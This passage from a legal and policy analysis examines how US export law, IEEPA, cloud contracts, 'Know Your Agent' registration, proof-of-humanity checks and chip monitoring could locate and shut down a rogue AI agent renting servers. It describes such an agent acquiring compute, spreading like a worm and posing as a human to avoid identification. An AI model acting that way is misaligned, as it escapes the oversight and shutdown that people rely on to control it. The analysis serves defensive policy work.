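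Export law is an even poorer fit. Section 744.24 depends on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters, and an agent has no headquarters. The section also gives BIS no power to make a data center switch off a machine. BIS could put a foreign host on the Entity List for refusing to disconnect an agent. That would threaten the host's future supply of chips, but the agent would keep running.

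The president could issue a new order under IEEPA, but that law applies only to dealings that involve a foreign interest. It is hard to see what that interest would be if an American company's AI agent rented American servers with money that no foreigner owned.

Often none of this would matter, because a provider can close an account under its own contract. Heim and colleagues say a provider could disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. An American cloud company that learned it was hosting a rogue agent would surely want to remove it. The harder problem is finding the right account. Two H100s running a language model look much the same whether the customer is a rogue agent or a start-up with a chatbot. A legal power to order a cut-off would be most useful against a host that refused to act, and many such hosts would be abroad.

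### What a rule for this danger would add

Egan and Heim raised the problem in a footnote in 2023. They wanted providers to make sure customers were legitimate legal entities, so that an AI model behaving like a worm could not get more computing power. But such a model would probably never have reached their scheme's threshold, which they set with the training of leading models in mind.

Later proposals would have businesses identify the agent as well as the customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that existing identification duties "identify the human and say nothing about the AI agent". It proposes that organizations admit only registered agents, each traceable to a responsible legal person and carrying a record of what that person had authorized it to do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" process, in which a company would find out who operates an agent,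 which model it runs on, what it may spend and who can pause it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) would make this a legal duty on both sides. An agent taking economically significant actions would need to belong to a registered legal entity, which the paper calls an A-corp, and businesses would have to verify the agent's credentials. Businesses would not normally learn which human was behind the entity, but investigators could. The paper also offers a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which would help here only if lawmakers counted cloud computing as one of those fields.

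These three proposals mostly concern ordinary commerce, in which a customer sends an agent to buy something and both sides want to know who is responsible. They work much less well against an agent that pretends to be human. *How to Count AIs* promises no new identification burden for people acting for themselves, so an agent posing as a person would face only the checks people face today. To stop rogue agents from doing this, a rule would have to require everyone who opens an account, including Americans, to provide either an agent's credentials or proof that they are human.

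A provider could reasonably require the proof of humanity included in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* when a customer opens an account, but not each time a server starts, because companies routinely use software to start servers automatically. A person could still pass the check and hand the account over to an AI system. The rule would also have to cover two-chip rentals, and therefore small hosts and marketplaces, which would revive the cost and privacy objections to the 2024 proposal.

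Authorities would also need emergency powers to back up identity checks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls for authorities to be able to trace a rogue AI to the hardware it is running on and shut down the data center quickly. RAND recommends that governments first agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it, and that they share information with developers and others, including the locations of computing resources.

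*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, suggests monitoring chips instead of customers. Monitoring each chip individually does not become less effective just because a dangerous model needs only a few chips, but finding hidden facilities becomes intractable as they get smaller. No US rule requires chip-level monitoring. It would also cover only specialized AI chips, so it would miss an agent that could run on older or general-purpose ones.
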